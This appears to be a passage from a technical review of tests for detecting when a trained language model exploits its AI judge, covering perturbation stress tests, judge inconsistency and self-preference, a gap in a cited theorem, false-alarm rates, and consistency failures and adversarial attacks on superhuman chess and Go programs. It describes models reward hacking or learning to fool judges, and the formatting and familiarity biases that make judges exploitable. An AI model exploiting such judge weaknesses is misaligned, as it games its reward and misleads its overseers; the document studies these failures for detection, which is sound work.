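The paper's main results, a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, exactly match those for summarisation judged by GPT-4, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge in its table. Elsewhere, the paper gives a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 75.2% for all 1,200 instances. By either precision figure, more than a quarter of the flags were wrong.

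The system in this setting combines the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks whether the judge's scores still agree with human scores, and the other looks for invalid reasoning behind correct answers. An ablation, which removes one part at a time, gives a better idea of what the stress test adds. It measures performance by F1, which combines precision and recall.

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
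| All three detectors | 0.734 |
| Without the stress test | 0.694 |
| Without format perturbations only | 0.696 |
| Without content perturbations only | 0.717 |
| A judge with instructions to resist tricks, used alone | 0.700 |
| That judge plus all three detectors | 0.789 |

The stress test helps more than either of the other detectors, but the gain is modest. Nearly all of that gain disappears without the format perturbations, which fits the doubts about what the paraphrases measure. Improving the judge's instructions helps slightly more than the other two detectors together, and the combination in the last row does best. A developer who suspects that a judge favors bullet points should probably start by telling it to ignore them.

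The gain doesn't depend entirely on which rewrites are used. When the test used three new kinds of rewrite, such as reordering sentences or making formal prose casual, with the same threshold, F1 fell only from 0.734 to 0.709. A separate control on genuine improvements in content had a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. That is encouraging for ordinary improvements, but nothing indicates that these improvements were beyond the judge's understanding.

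Akter and colleagues also report that warnings came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and each run had ten. In the summarisation runs, however, the warning came from the detector that compares the judge's scores with human ones. Its alarm went off at the third checkpoint with one judge and the fourth with the other, even though the paper's protocol reserves the first five for calibration and allows no alarms then. We can therefore infer little from the lead time about how early perturbations alone would reveal a problem.

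### Testing the judge instead of the model

The judge can cause a collapse in score, so it makes sense to test the judge first. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool from the research organisation RAND that adds blank lines, extra spaces or indentation to answers, paraphrases them, and makes them longer or shorter. None of these changes should alter the judge's score. The tool also rewrites answers so that the correct verdict changes, and submits identical copies to check whether the judge gives them the same score.

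These perturbations closely resemble those in the Evaluator Stress Test but lead to a different conclusion. If extra blank lines change the mark, Dev and colleagues count that against the judge, whereas Akter and colleagues use similar changes to decide whether a model has exploited the judge. Both can be right about the same answer, because a model can only exploit a weakness the judge already has. However, many answers will trigger that weakness by accident.

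Dev and colleagues tested four judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all of them. They report average results for each kind of change on three of the benchmarks, and on two of those, formatting changes generally did more harm than paraphrasing. On student essays, which the judges marked from 1 to 6, they gave the expected mark to 60% of the paraphrased essays, between 35% and 52.5% of the reformatted ones, and only 37.5% of the identical copies. Unchanged essays can't be harder to mark than paraphrased ones, so much of the variation must come from something other than the changes, and the comparison between formatting and paraphrasing needs care. With about ten samples per test, one essay can move a judge's result by ten percentage points.

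A newer tool handles this better by measuring the judge's ordinary inconsistency first. In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash mark 250 conversations from 1 to 10. Repeating the same request changed 4.0% of the marks by more than the allowed one point, while reordering the marking criteria changed 15.9% by more than that. One answer's average mark dropped from 9.5 to 2.0 even though neither the answer nor the content of the criteria had changed, and someone who saw only that drop might have suspected an exploit.

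Their tool also chooses perturbations to suit the marking criteria. For these conversations, it left out changes in length because the criteria reward depth, so a longer answer could deserve a better mark. The harness treats length as something that shouldn't matter as long as the facts stay the same, which isn't right for every task either.

Inconsistent marking can change G substantially because the original's score enters both sensitivities. Suppose the judge marked the concise summary 0.2 lower but marked all the variants as before. Its format sensitivity would fall from 0.08 to −0.12 and its content sensitivity from 0.15 to −0.05. G would rise from 0.35 to about 0.71, and the test would flag a good summary as an exploit. Averaging several marks for the original would make this less likely.

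Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) checked equivalence more carefully in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They tested judges that read records of an AI agent's actions and decided whether it had broken a safety policy. They kept the records fixed and reworded the policy, and three people certified that each rewording had the same force, scope and exceptions as the original. After subtracting the verdict changes that occurred when they repeated an identical request, they found that rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge they tried, rewording changed no more verdicts than repetition did, so better judges may reduce this problem.

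A consistent score can also be a bad sign, because the judge may be missing most of what changes. In Hassell and colleagues' MAWILE experiments, Google's small Gemma 3 4B was the steadiest of three judges on the conversations, changing its mark after fewer than 3% of the harmless edits. But it was also the least accurate, and it lowered its mark for only about half of the answers that the researchers had deliberately made worse. On school mathematics problems, it detected only about a tenth of the damaged answers.

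## Why can a real improvement fail the test when the evaluator does not understand it?

Most of the judges described so far marked work they could at least read, such as summaries and school essays. A model that outperforms its judge will sometimes produce work that the judge can't follow. Suppose a model finds a correct proof by a method new to the judge. A tester reformats the proof, the score drops sharply, and the test flags the proof as an exploit.

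The test can wrongly fail a better proof for four reasons. The judge may have graded the proof on its layout because it couldn't follow the mathematics. The reformatting may have broken the proof. The judge may mark down unfamiliar methods, which distorts all the scores that the test compares. Or the original layout may have helped make the proof good.

### A judge that marks the layout

A judge that can't follow a proof can still see whether it is laid out like one. Suppose the judge gives a proof 0.80 in numbered steps, 0.60 in plain paragraphs, and 0.79 when it is paraphrased but keeps the steps. In the Evaluator Stress Test, the format sensitivity is then 0.20 and the content sensitivity 0.01, so G is about 0.95, far above the threshold of 0.6. A nonsensical proof in the same numbered steps would get much the same scores. The high G correctly shows that the judge relies on layout, but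 it doesn't show whether the proof is right.

Some judges react surprisingly little to content. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a test in which the organisers shuffled the words of answers or paired the answers with the wrong kind of source material. The average rating from Google's Gemma 3 27B fell from 82.9 to 32.9, while the rating from the smaller Mistral 7B fell only from 62.5 to 55.4. A judge that barely reacts to scrambled words would hardly react to a careful paraphrase.

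Better judges show a milder form of this. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write more than 1,300 proofs for 272 university-level problems. Experts and seven language-model judges marked the proofs from 0 to 1. Two judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, tended to give higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, though the correlations were small (0.17 and 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

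A result in Gupta and Joshi's survey shows how a tester could misread this kind of collapse. Researchers trained a model against a reward model that scores each step of a solution. When they rephrased the trained model's solutions, 43% of its gain in reward vanished. Gupta and Joshi reasonably conclude that such reward models favour surface form over valid logic. But that doesn't mean 43% of the gain was fake, because the reward model may have underrated the rephrased solutions.

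How the tester asks for a verdict also matters. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a study of judges that handle both images and text, found that harmless changes affected the judges least when they scored one answer at a time. When they had to choose between two equally good answers, they tended to prefer one anyway.

### Rewrites that break the proof

Some work depends on its exact wording. In analysis, "for every ε there is an N that works for every x" describes uniform convergence, while "for every ε and every x there is an N" describes the weaker property of pointwise convergence. A rewriter trying to make the sentence read better could easily turn one into the other, making a correct proof wrong. Confusing these two properties is one of the subtle but fatal errors that Gonzalez and colleagues describe in proofs written by models.

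An audit that compares embeddings would probably rate the two sentences as very similar, because they share nearly all their words. The stress test's other audit checks whether each version follows from the other. It should do better, but only if the auditing model detects that pointwise convergence doesn't imply uniform convergence.

A change in layout can do similar damage. A proof by contradiction starts from an assumption that holds only until the contradiction appears. If a rewriter turns the proof into bullet points, the assumption and the steps that follow from it can look like false claims. A judge that notices them will lower the score, and the test will count the drop as sensitivity to format. If a paraphrase had caused the same drop, content sensitivity would have gone up and G would have gone down. The same kind of mistake can therefore cause a false alarm or hide an exploit,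 depending on which set of rewrites contains it.

People caught the 23 rewrites that slipped through the stress test's audits because they could understand the texts. If no person could understand a proof, perhaps nobody would notice such a rewrite. In one case from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a language model graded a Putnam competition proof with and without supporting material such as a reference solution. With the material, it identified a key inequality that fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point out of 7. Without it, the model judged the proof "essentially correct" and gave full marks. A grader like that couldn't tell whether a rewrite had dropped a condition that an inequality depends on.

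### A preference for familiar text

Language models tend to favour text that resembles what they would have written. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, but there was too little data to establish a bias.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared replies from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

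To find out why, Wataoka and colleagues looked at perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. They used open models because they couldn't get perplexities from GPT-4. Most of these models favoured the less surprising reply more strongly than people did, and for most of them this preference was about the same whether or not they had written the reply. This suggests that models favour their own text mainly because it is familiar to them. Wataoka and colleagues add that surprising text may come from areas the judge doesn't fully understand. If that is right, a judge will tend to score an improvement lower when it is unfamiliar.

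Later studies have complicated this explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gave judges pairs of answers in English and Chinese. The correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and a bias towards English remained even when both answers had the same perplexity. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out in its review of this research that real differences in quality can also look like favouritism, because a strong model's own answers may be better. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no bias towards answers from the judge's own family of models once they accounted for the experts' marks.

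The results also vary between judges. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking difficult mathematics step by step, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but 85.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 treated the two models' steps more evenly. A preference for familiar text seems real, but its size depends on the judge and the task, and perplexity explains only part of it.

More direct evidence comes from correct work that judges rejected. In the QEDBENCH study, DeepSeek-V3 failed 12.3% of the proofs that experts passed, the highest rate of the seven judges. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to a failure to generalise beyond standard proof templates. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave marks about 0.15 lower than the experts, apparently because they penalised proofs for skipping steps that any specialist would fill in. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, describes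 judges rejecting correct competition solutions because they used uncommon notation or non-standard derivations.

The experts could understand all of this work, so they could tell that the judges were wrong. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that even their experts may have missed some valid but unusual proofs.

### When the layout is the improvement

A tester decides in advance which features are irrelevant, and can base that decision only on what they already understand. Imagine a clerk who has only ever used Roman numerals and receives a page of long multiplication in Arabic numerals. The clerk converts every number to Roman numerals to check that the notation makes no difference. Each number keeps its value, so an equivalence audit would approve the conversion. But long multiplication works by lining up digits in columns, so the converted calculation no longer makes sense. The page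 fails the test because the clerk assumed that the notation, which was the improvement, was only formatting.

Evaluators already disagree about which features matter in ordinary tasks. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), four language models judged two customer-service agents. The benchmark's reward, which checks whether the agent left the database in the correct state, put one agent nine points ahead. One judge reversed the order because it penalised a procedural habit that the reward ignores. Which evaluator was right depends on whether the habit matters to the company or its customers, and comparing the two scores can't settle that.

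### The missing term in the theorem

The theorem that accompanies the Evaluator Stress Test appears to rule out false alarms for underrated work. According to Akter and colleagues, if G is above the threshold τ, then

E[J(y) − H(y)] ≥ τ/(1 − τ) · Δcnt − δ

where E means the expected value and δ is the most that an approved rewrite can change the quality, which they put at no more than 0.15. If the right-hand side is zero or more, the judge cannot have underrated the flagged answer. A fuller version subtracts another term to allow for mistakes in the audits.

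The proof replaces the quality of the original, H(y), with the quality of the reformatted version, H(Ty). The two differ by at most δ, so

J(y) − H(y) ≥ [J(y) − J(Ty)] + [J(Ty) − H(Ty)] − δ.

The first bracket is the format sensitivity, and a high G ensures that it is large compared with the content sensitivity. The second bracket is the judge's error on the reformatted answer, which the proof drops without justification. Dropping it is safe if the judge rates the reformatted answer at or above its true quality, but if the judge underrates the answer, the bracket is negative and the guarantee can fail.

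Take an excellent answer with a quality of 0.9 both before and after reformatting. The judge doesn't understand it and gives the original 0.6, the reformatted version 0.4 and the paraphrase 0.5. The format sensitivity is 0.2 and the content sensitivity is 0.1, so G is 0.67 and the test flags the answer. With τ = 0.6, the theorem gives

J − H ≥ 1.5 × 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.

The true value is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so the judge has badly underrated the answer, while the theorem implies that it hasn't underrated it at all. The missing bracket, 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, is more than enough to account for the difference. The fuller version also fails, because the largest change in score is 0.2. Even if every audit were wrong, the extra term would lower the bound only to −0.2, which is still above the true value.

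Putting the bracket back makes the inequality correct but useless for this purpose, because a tester would need to know the quality of the reformatted answer to use it. A tester who knew that would already know the quality of the original to within 0.15 and wouldn't need the test.

The theorem's hidden assumption is often reasonable, because judges tend to be lenient. In QEDBENCH, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The three best judges in SLMJury made about 60–65% of their errors by accepting a wrong answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that wrongly accepted answers made up at least 70% of errors in 14 of 20 conditions, although weak judges' errors split about evenly between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones.

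But some evaluators are too strict. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Even a lenient judge may underrate the best work. It can easily overrate a poor answer, but it has almost no room to overrate one whose true quality is close to the maximum score, so if it misjudges that answer, the mark will nearly always be too low.

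### Same scores, different quality

No replacement for G can solve this problem if it uses only the judge's scores, because it would give the same result for the excellent answer above and for an exploit that happens to get the same marks.

| | Genuine improvement | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Score of the original | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Score after reformatting | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score after paraphrasing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
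| G | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Score minus quality | −0.3 | +0.3 |

If a genuine improvement and an exploit get the same score on every variant, any rule that uses only those scores must give both the same verdict, so it will either flag the improvement or miss the exploit. This is true of any threshold, average or trained classifier, however many variants are tested. Adding variants helps only if the judge scores the two answers differently on at least one of them.

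Real scores are noisy, so exact ties are rare, but a similar limit applies. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) notes that a standard statistical result, Le Cam's method, limits how well any verifier can separate valid work from invalid work. The limit depends on the total variation distance between the two groups, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event. Here the event is a particular set of scores, such as all those that a test would flag. For any test,

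false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance.

In the stress test, the reported false-alarm rate is 6.2% and the reported miss rate is 21.4%, so the distance for those answers must be at least 0.724. If the judge understood so little of more advanced work that the distance shrank to 0.1, a test that still caught 78.6% of the exploits would have to flag at least 68.6% of the genuine improvements. Nobody knows the real distance for work that judges can't follow.

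One objection is that a judge's biases should cancel when the same judge scores a model's behaviour before and after a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that the judge need not be more capable than the model, though it accepts that the judge can't detect a change that lies entirely in its blind spots. As a check, the paper compared two samples from the same model and found no difference, whatever mistakes the judge made.

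That check works because the judge makes the same mistakes on both samples, but a judge can make different mistakes on two different models. Li tested this with 35 coding agents on 250 real software issues, using the projects' own tests to determine which patches worked. Three judges each compared 20 pairs of agents, most of them pairing an older release with a newer one. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two agents. In one pair, the newer agent solved 0.4 percentage points fewer issues, but two judges rated it 8.0 and 9.6 points better. A perturbation can also change a judge's errors, so using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee that the errors cancel.

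### What outside information must add

To tell the two answers in the table apart, a tester needs evidence that depends on their quality and doesn't come from this judge's opinion. The tester can get it by running the code, using a formal proof checker, or asking a second judge that has been shown to understand the work. If an answer and its rewrite are equivalent, reliably knowing the quality of either one is also enough.

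Labelled examples also help, but they have to resemble the work being judged. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of an old model's correct patches and 40% of its wrong ones. A new model gets 60% of its patches right. The judge still accepts 80% of the correct patches, but it accepts 50% of the wrong ones because they are more convincing. It therefore accepts 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68% of the new patches. A developer who corrects this figure using the old error rates gets (68 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 70%, which is ten points too high. The more convincing mistakes added four points to the acceptance rate, and the correction increased that to ten by dividing by 0.4, the difference between the old acceptance rates.

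This happened in Li's experiment, where the judges' raw scores misstated the difference between two agents by 3.8 points on average, and correcting them with labels for the older agent's outputs raised the error to 19.5 points. Li recommends labelling a sample of outputs from both current candidates instead. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's scores made the resulting interval only 5% narrower, so nearly all the precision came from the labels.

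### How many flags would be wrong?

The following example uses figures that Akter and colleagues report to illustrate how much the false-alarm rate matters, but it does not measure what happens with unfamiliar work. If 17.1% of 1,000 answers exploit the judge and a test catches 78.6% of those exploits, it correctly flags about 134 answers.

If the test also flags 6.2% of the 829 genuine answers, it produces 51 false alarms, and about 72% of all flags are correct. At a false-alarm rate of 18.3%, which Akter and colleagues observed when format rewrites failed the audits, it produces 152 false alarms, and only 47% of flags are correct. This assumes that the test catches the same share of exploits in both cases.

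An overall figure can also hide the loss of the most valuable answers. Suppose 40 of the genuine answers are improvements that the judge can't follow, and the test flags half of them while still flagging 6.2% of the other genuine answers. The share of flags that are correct falls only from 72% to about 66%. Most developers would probably accept that without realising they were discarding half of the advances they most wanted to keep.

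Reinforcement learning experiments by Akter and colleagues suggest that new strategies can trigger false alarms, although their detectors don't perturb anything. In 42% of the 50 false alarms the team examined, the program had found a new but legitimate strategy. One simulated runner, for example, triggered an alarm by trying to run backwards, which eventually led to a 12% gain in energy efficiency.

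### Does the problem grow as models pull ahead?

No published study seems to have measured how an invariance test's false-alarm rate changes as the model becomes more capable than its judge. The closest evidence is on how often judges accept correct and incorrect work, and much of it suggests that they miss errors.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and check one another's answers. Stronger models made mistakes that were much harder to spot. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math answers from the small Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Correct answers from stronger models were also slightly more likely to be accepted. Li found a similar pattern in code. Judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. The acceptance rate for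 working patches also rose with capability, but more slowly.

On this evidence, evaluators seem to give stronger models the benefit of the doubt. But to compare models fairly, Zhou and colleagues measured how often evaluators accepted correct answers only on problems that every model had solved at least once. This excludes any problem that only the strongest models could solve, and those are the cases that matter most here.

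Their results on difficulty are more relevant and suggest the opposite. As problems got harder, the checkers accepted fewer of the correct answers. Many checkers solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the given one, so a checker that got the problem wrong could reject a correct answer for disagreeing with it. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained this kind of mistake. A model that surpasses its judge will correctly answer more problems that the judge gets wrong, so these rejections could become more common even if the judge is generally more likely to accept answers from stronger models.

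The size of the gap may also matter less than the judge's ability. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics with a judge's verdict as the reward. In two comparisons Wang chose in advance, the model whose judge was further ahead of it learned to fool that judge sooner, in one case 3.5 times as fast. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less in the end. But with only 12 combinations of model and judge, Wang couldn't separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's accuracy. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they marked, and the experiment counted only wrong answers that the judges accepted.

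A direct test would start with correct solutions to problems that the stronger model can solve and the judge cannot. Researchers would apply provably harmless perturbations to these solutions and count how often the judge's score fell sharply. Repeating this with judges of different strengths would show whether false alarms become more common as the gap between the model and the judge widens.

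## Do systems already better than people pass such tests?

Chess and Go programs are partly comparable to models that have become more capable than their evaluators. The programs beat the best human players, and anyone who knows the rules can see who won a game without understanding the moves. Since their ability is not in doubt, we can check whether it leads them to pass invariance tests. It mostly does, but some of the failures are dramatic.

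### Rules the true answers must obey

Fluri and colleagues designed their consistency checks for models whose answers people cannot mark. A check needs a relation P between several inputs and a relation Q between their true answers, such that P guarantees Q. If f(x) is the model's answer to x, the model is consistent when, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

In an invariance test, P means that the inputs are equivalent and Q means that the answers match. Other rules don't require matching answers. For example, Argentina's chance of getting through the group stage of a World Cup can't be lower than its chance of winning the tournament. A reader can notice when a model's forecasts break this rule without being skilled at forecasting.

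Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any person, on four rules:

- Turning or reflecting the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and nobody can castle.
- Swapping the two sides makes no difference to the player about to move.
- If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the expected result.
- Making the engine's own recommended move should hardly change its evaluation.

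Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. To test the first rule, Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions, compared each with seven rotated or mirrored versions, and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. For the other rules, they used 400,000 positions from master games. They also tested Stockfish, another superhuman engine, after adjusting its search until the two engines scored about equally against each other. The table gives the share of positions in which the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 or 0.5.

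| Change | Leela, over 0.05 | Leela, over 0.5 | Stockfish, over 0.05 | Stockfish, over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected | 20.2% | 0.09% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Recommended move made | 19.5% | 0.03% | 25.6% | 1.1% |
| Only legal move made | 6.3% | 0.01% | 11.1% | 0.8% |
| Sides swapped | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 25.0% | 0.9% |

A change of 0.05 in Leela's evaluation is small, but a change of 0.5 is half the distance from a draw to a certain win. Turning the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in about 180 of the 200,000 positions.

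Stockfish's evaluations reach −1 and 1 more easily than Leela's, which inflates its differences, so the columns are not exactly comparable. But this inflation can't explain why Stockfish had fewer small failures than Leela on turned boards. Two engines of equal strength can evidently be inconsistent in quite different ways.

More search makes Leela more consistent, but slowly. On the recommended-move rule, eight times as much search cut failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counts as a failure, or by about 1.4 to 1.9 for each doubling.

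The failure rate also depends on how the tester picks positions. When Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to look for boards that Leela evaluated inconsistently, Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.5 on 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions, compared with 0.05% of random ones. A tester who searches hard enough will probably find a failure, even in a very strong system.

### What a violation says about the engine

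Each violation proves that at least one evaluation is wrong, and sometimes the mistake matters. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. But this doesn't show that Leela is a weak player, let alone that it wins by cheating.

In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues looked for the cause of such differences in Stockfish. An earlier study had found many inconsistencies, but it let Stockfish look only ten half-moves ahead and included randomly generated positions. Martin and colleagues reproduced that result, then found far fewer inconsistencies when they used deeper searches and positions from real games. For any given position, the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth.

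They traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish examines the legal moves. Transforming the board can change that order, so a search that stops early may give a different evaluation. Searching to depth 20 didn't always prevent this. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish put White ahead by 0.66 pawns, but when the sides were swapped it put the same player ahead by 2.17.

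Martin and colleagues conclude that these violations are "not a bug, but a feature" of how engines search, whereas Fluri and colleagues count every violation as a real bug. They mostly disagree about what to call a bug. One of the two evaluations is wrong either way, but there may be nothing in the program to repair. A tester who suspects exploitation can give the system more time on both versions. If the gap closes, limited search probably caused it. More time would not stop the fake ReLU kernel from failing on negative inputs.

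Passing one check is weak evidence that a system will pass the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, large violations of the rule that the two probabilities must add up to one fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But large differences between its forecasts for paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### Language models on turned boards

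Much weaker chess evaluators are also much less consistent. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) had six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluate 500 pawnless positions and the same positions with the board rotated 180 degrees. They counted a pair as consistent if the two evaluations were within three pawns of each other, a generous margin. The best model's evaluations were consistent for 10.6% of the pairs.

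The models often rejected the turned positions as illegal, and in 818 answers they wrongly reported a second king. In 444 of the 500 turned positions, White's king stood on one of the two rows where Black's pieces normally start. The half-turn is harmless under the rules of chess, but it makes a position look very unusual. A model that has learned mostly from ordinary games may fail for that reason alone.

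On the other four kinds of change that Hu and colleagues tried, ranking the models by consistency gave the same order as ranking them by agreement with Stockfish, except that the top two swapped places. So when models differ greatly in ability, inconsistency can be a useful sign of weakness. It is much less informative about systems of similar strength, as the example of Leela and Stockfish shows.

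How testers handle missing answers can also distort a comparison. GPT-5.1 had the largest average gap on turned boards, based on the 366 of 500 pairs in which it gave ordinary scores to both positions. DeepSeek Chat's average was much lower, but it came from only 32 pairs. The other pairs, which included refusals and scores extreme enough to mean forced checkmate, were left out of the average.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a weak player

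In Go, a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacking program trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned to get it to form a group of stones in a closed loop, which KataGo then failed to protect from capture.

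This attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. The attack could succeed even when KataGo used ten million steps of search per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out by hand against several superhuman programs. Yet the attacking program loses to amateurs.

A simple way to test a high win rate is to change the opponent. When an attacker trained to beat KataGo plays an amateur instead, its win rate collapses, and a tester would rightly conclude that the attacker had exploited a weakness in KataGo. But KataGo's win rate also collapses when it plays the attacker instead of an ordinary opponent, and it would clearly be wrong to conclude from this that KataGo can't play Go.

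The attacker does badly against even modest players, while KataGo loses in unusual positions that another program had to be trained to produce. A tester therefore learns more from how consistently a score holds up across ordinary opponents and positions than from whether some change can lower it.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examines three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added hand-made examples of the loop to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. For the third, they built a new program that uses a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each program. More search generally makes the defending program harder to beat.

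| Program under attack | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original loop | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on hand-made examples | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same program | New loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further examples | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
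| The same program | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted loop | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from making the recapture it needs. Most of the other attacks are variations on the loop.

The defences did work against attacks the programs had already faced. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games. The next attackers changed the size and position of the loop or the stones inside it. These differences are subtle to people and make the loop no harder for them to defend against.

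This is one case where weaker players can carry out the equivalence audit for a superhuman one, because they can see that the variants call for the same defence. Tseng and colleagues could therefore tell that KataGo, though its ability is real, had partly learned particular shapes instead of the general idea.

Extra search sometimes compensates for the weakness. The newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the defended KataGo used 512 steps of search, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Even at 512 steps, KataGo is well above the level that Tseng and colleagues consider superhuman.

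### Move 37

Conversely, people can mistake good play for an error, as happened in 2016 when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, professional commentators at first assumed this was a mistake.

Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the year before, says in a Google Arts & Culture exhibit that the move "goes against all conventional teaching". AlphaGo calculated a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a human player would choose it. AlphaGo won the game and, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, four of the match's five games.

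Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo first on thousands of expert games and then by having it play against versions of itself. A judge trained only on the expert games to score moves by how closely they resembled expert play would have given move 37 a very low score. The result of the game didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the move. But one win is weak evidence about a single move, because a strong program can win despite a mistake. The match result is better evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player than that move 37 was the best choice.

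It would also be hard to design a good invariance test for such a move. Rotating the board is safe because the rules of Go are the same in every direction, so a consistent program should choose the matching point. Shifting a distant stone by one point is less safe, even if it might look harmless to a commentator. Someone who can't see why the move works can't tell which stones it depends on, so a different choice after that shift would prove nothing.

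AlphaGo could also misjudge unfamiliar moves, even by a weaker player. Hu and colleagues recount that at move 78 of the fourth game, Lee played a move AlphaGo had not anticipated. AlphaGo then made an error and lost its only game of the match.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

Recent language models also combine great ability with occasional basic errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with one original and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

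The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and closely related variants, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

Much of this drop could come from occasional random mistakes. A model that gets a random 3% of answers wrong will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), even if the wording has no effect. As with inconsistent judges, a tester has to compare results across the variants with results from repeated tries at the same question.

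Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four tries, so the questions also aren't a random sample of easy tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

Kelly and colleagues contrast these slips with AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A computer-checked proof remains valid even if the model that helped produce it miscounts mugs. Inconsistency on one kind of task is weak evidence against an achievement on another, so a test should use tasks close to the ability in question.

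### Cutting the reasoning short

One detection method looks at how much reasoning a model needs before it can get the reward. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the idea that an exploit usually takes less work than the task. Their test, TRACE, cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points and forces it to answer immediately. If r(t) is the average reward after the model has used a fraction t of its reasoning, then

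TRACE score = ∫₀¹ r(t) dt,

which is the area under the curve of reward against reasoning used. A model that can get the reward only after 80% of its reasoning scores about 0.2, and one that can get it from the start scores about 1. In most invariance tests, a collapse in reward counts against the model. Here a reward that survives the cut does.

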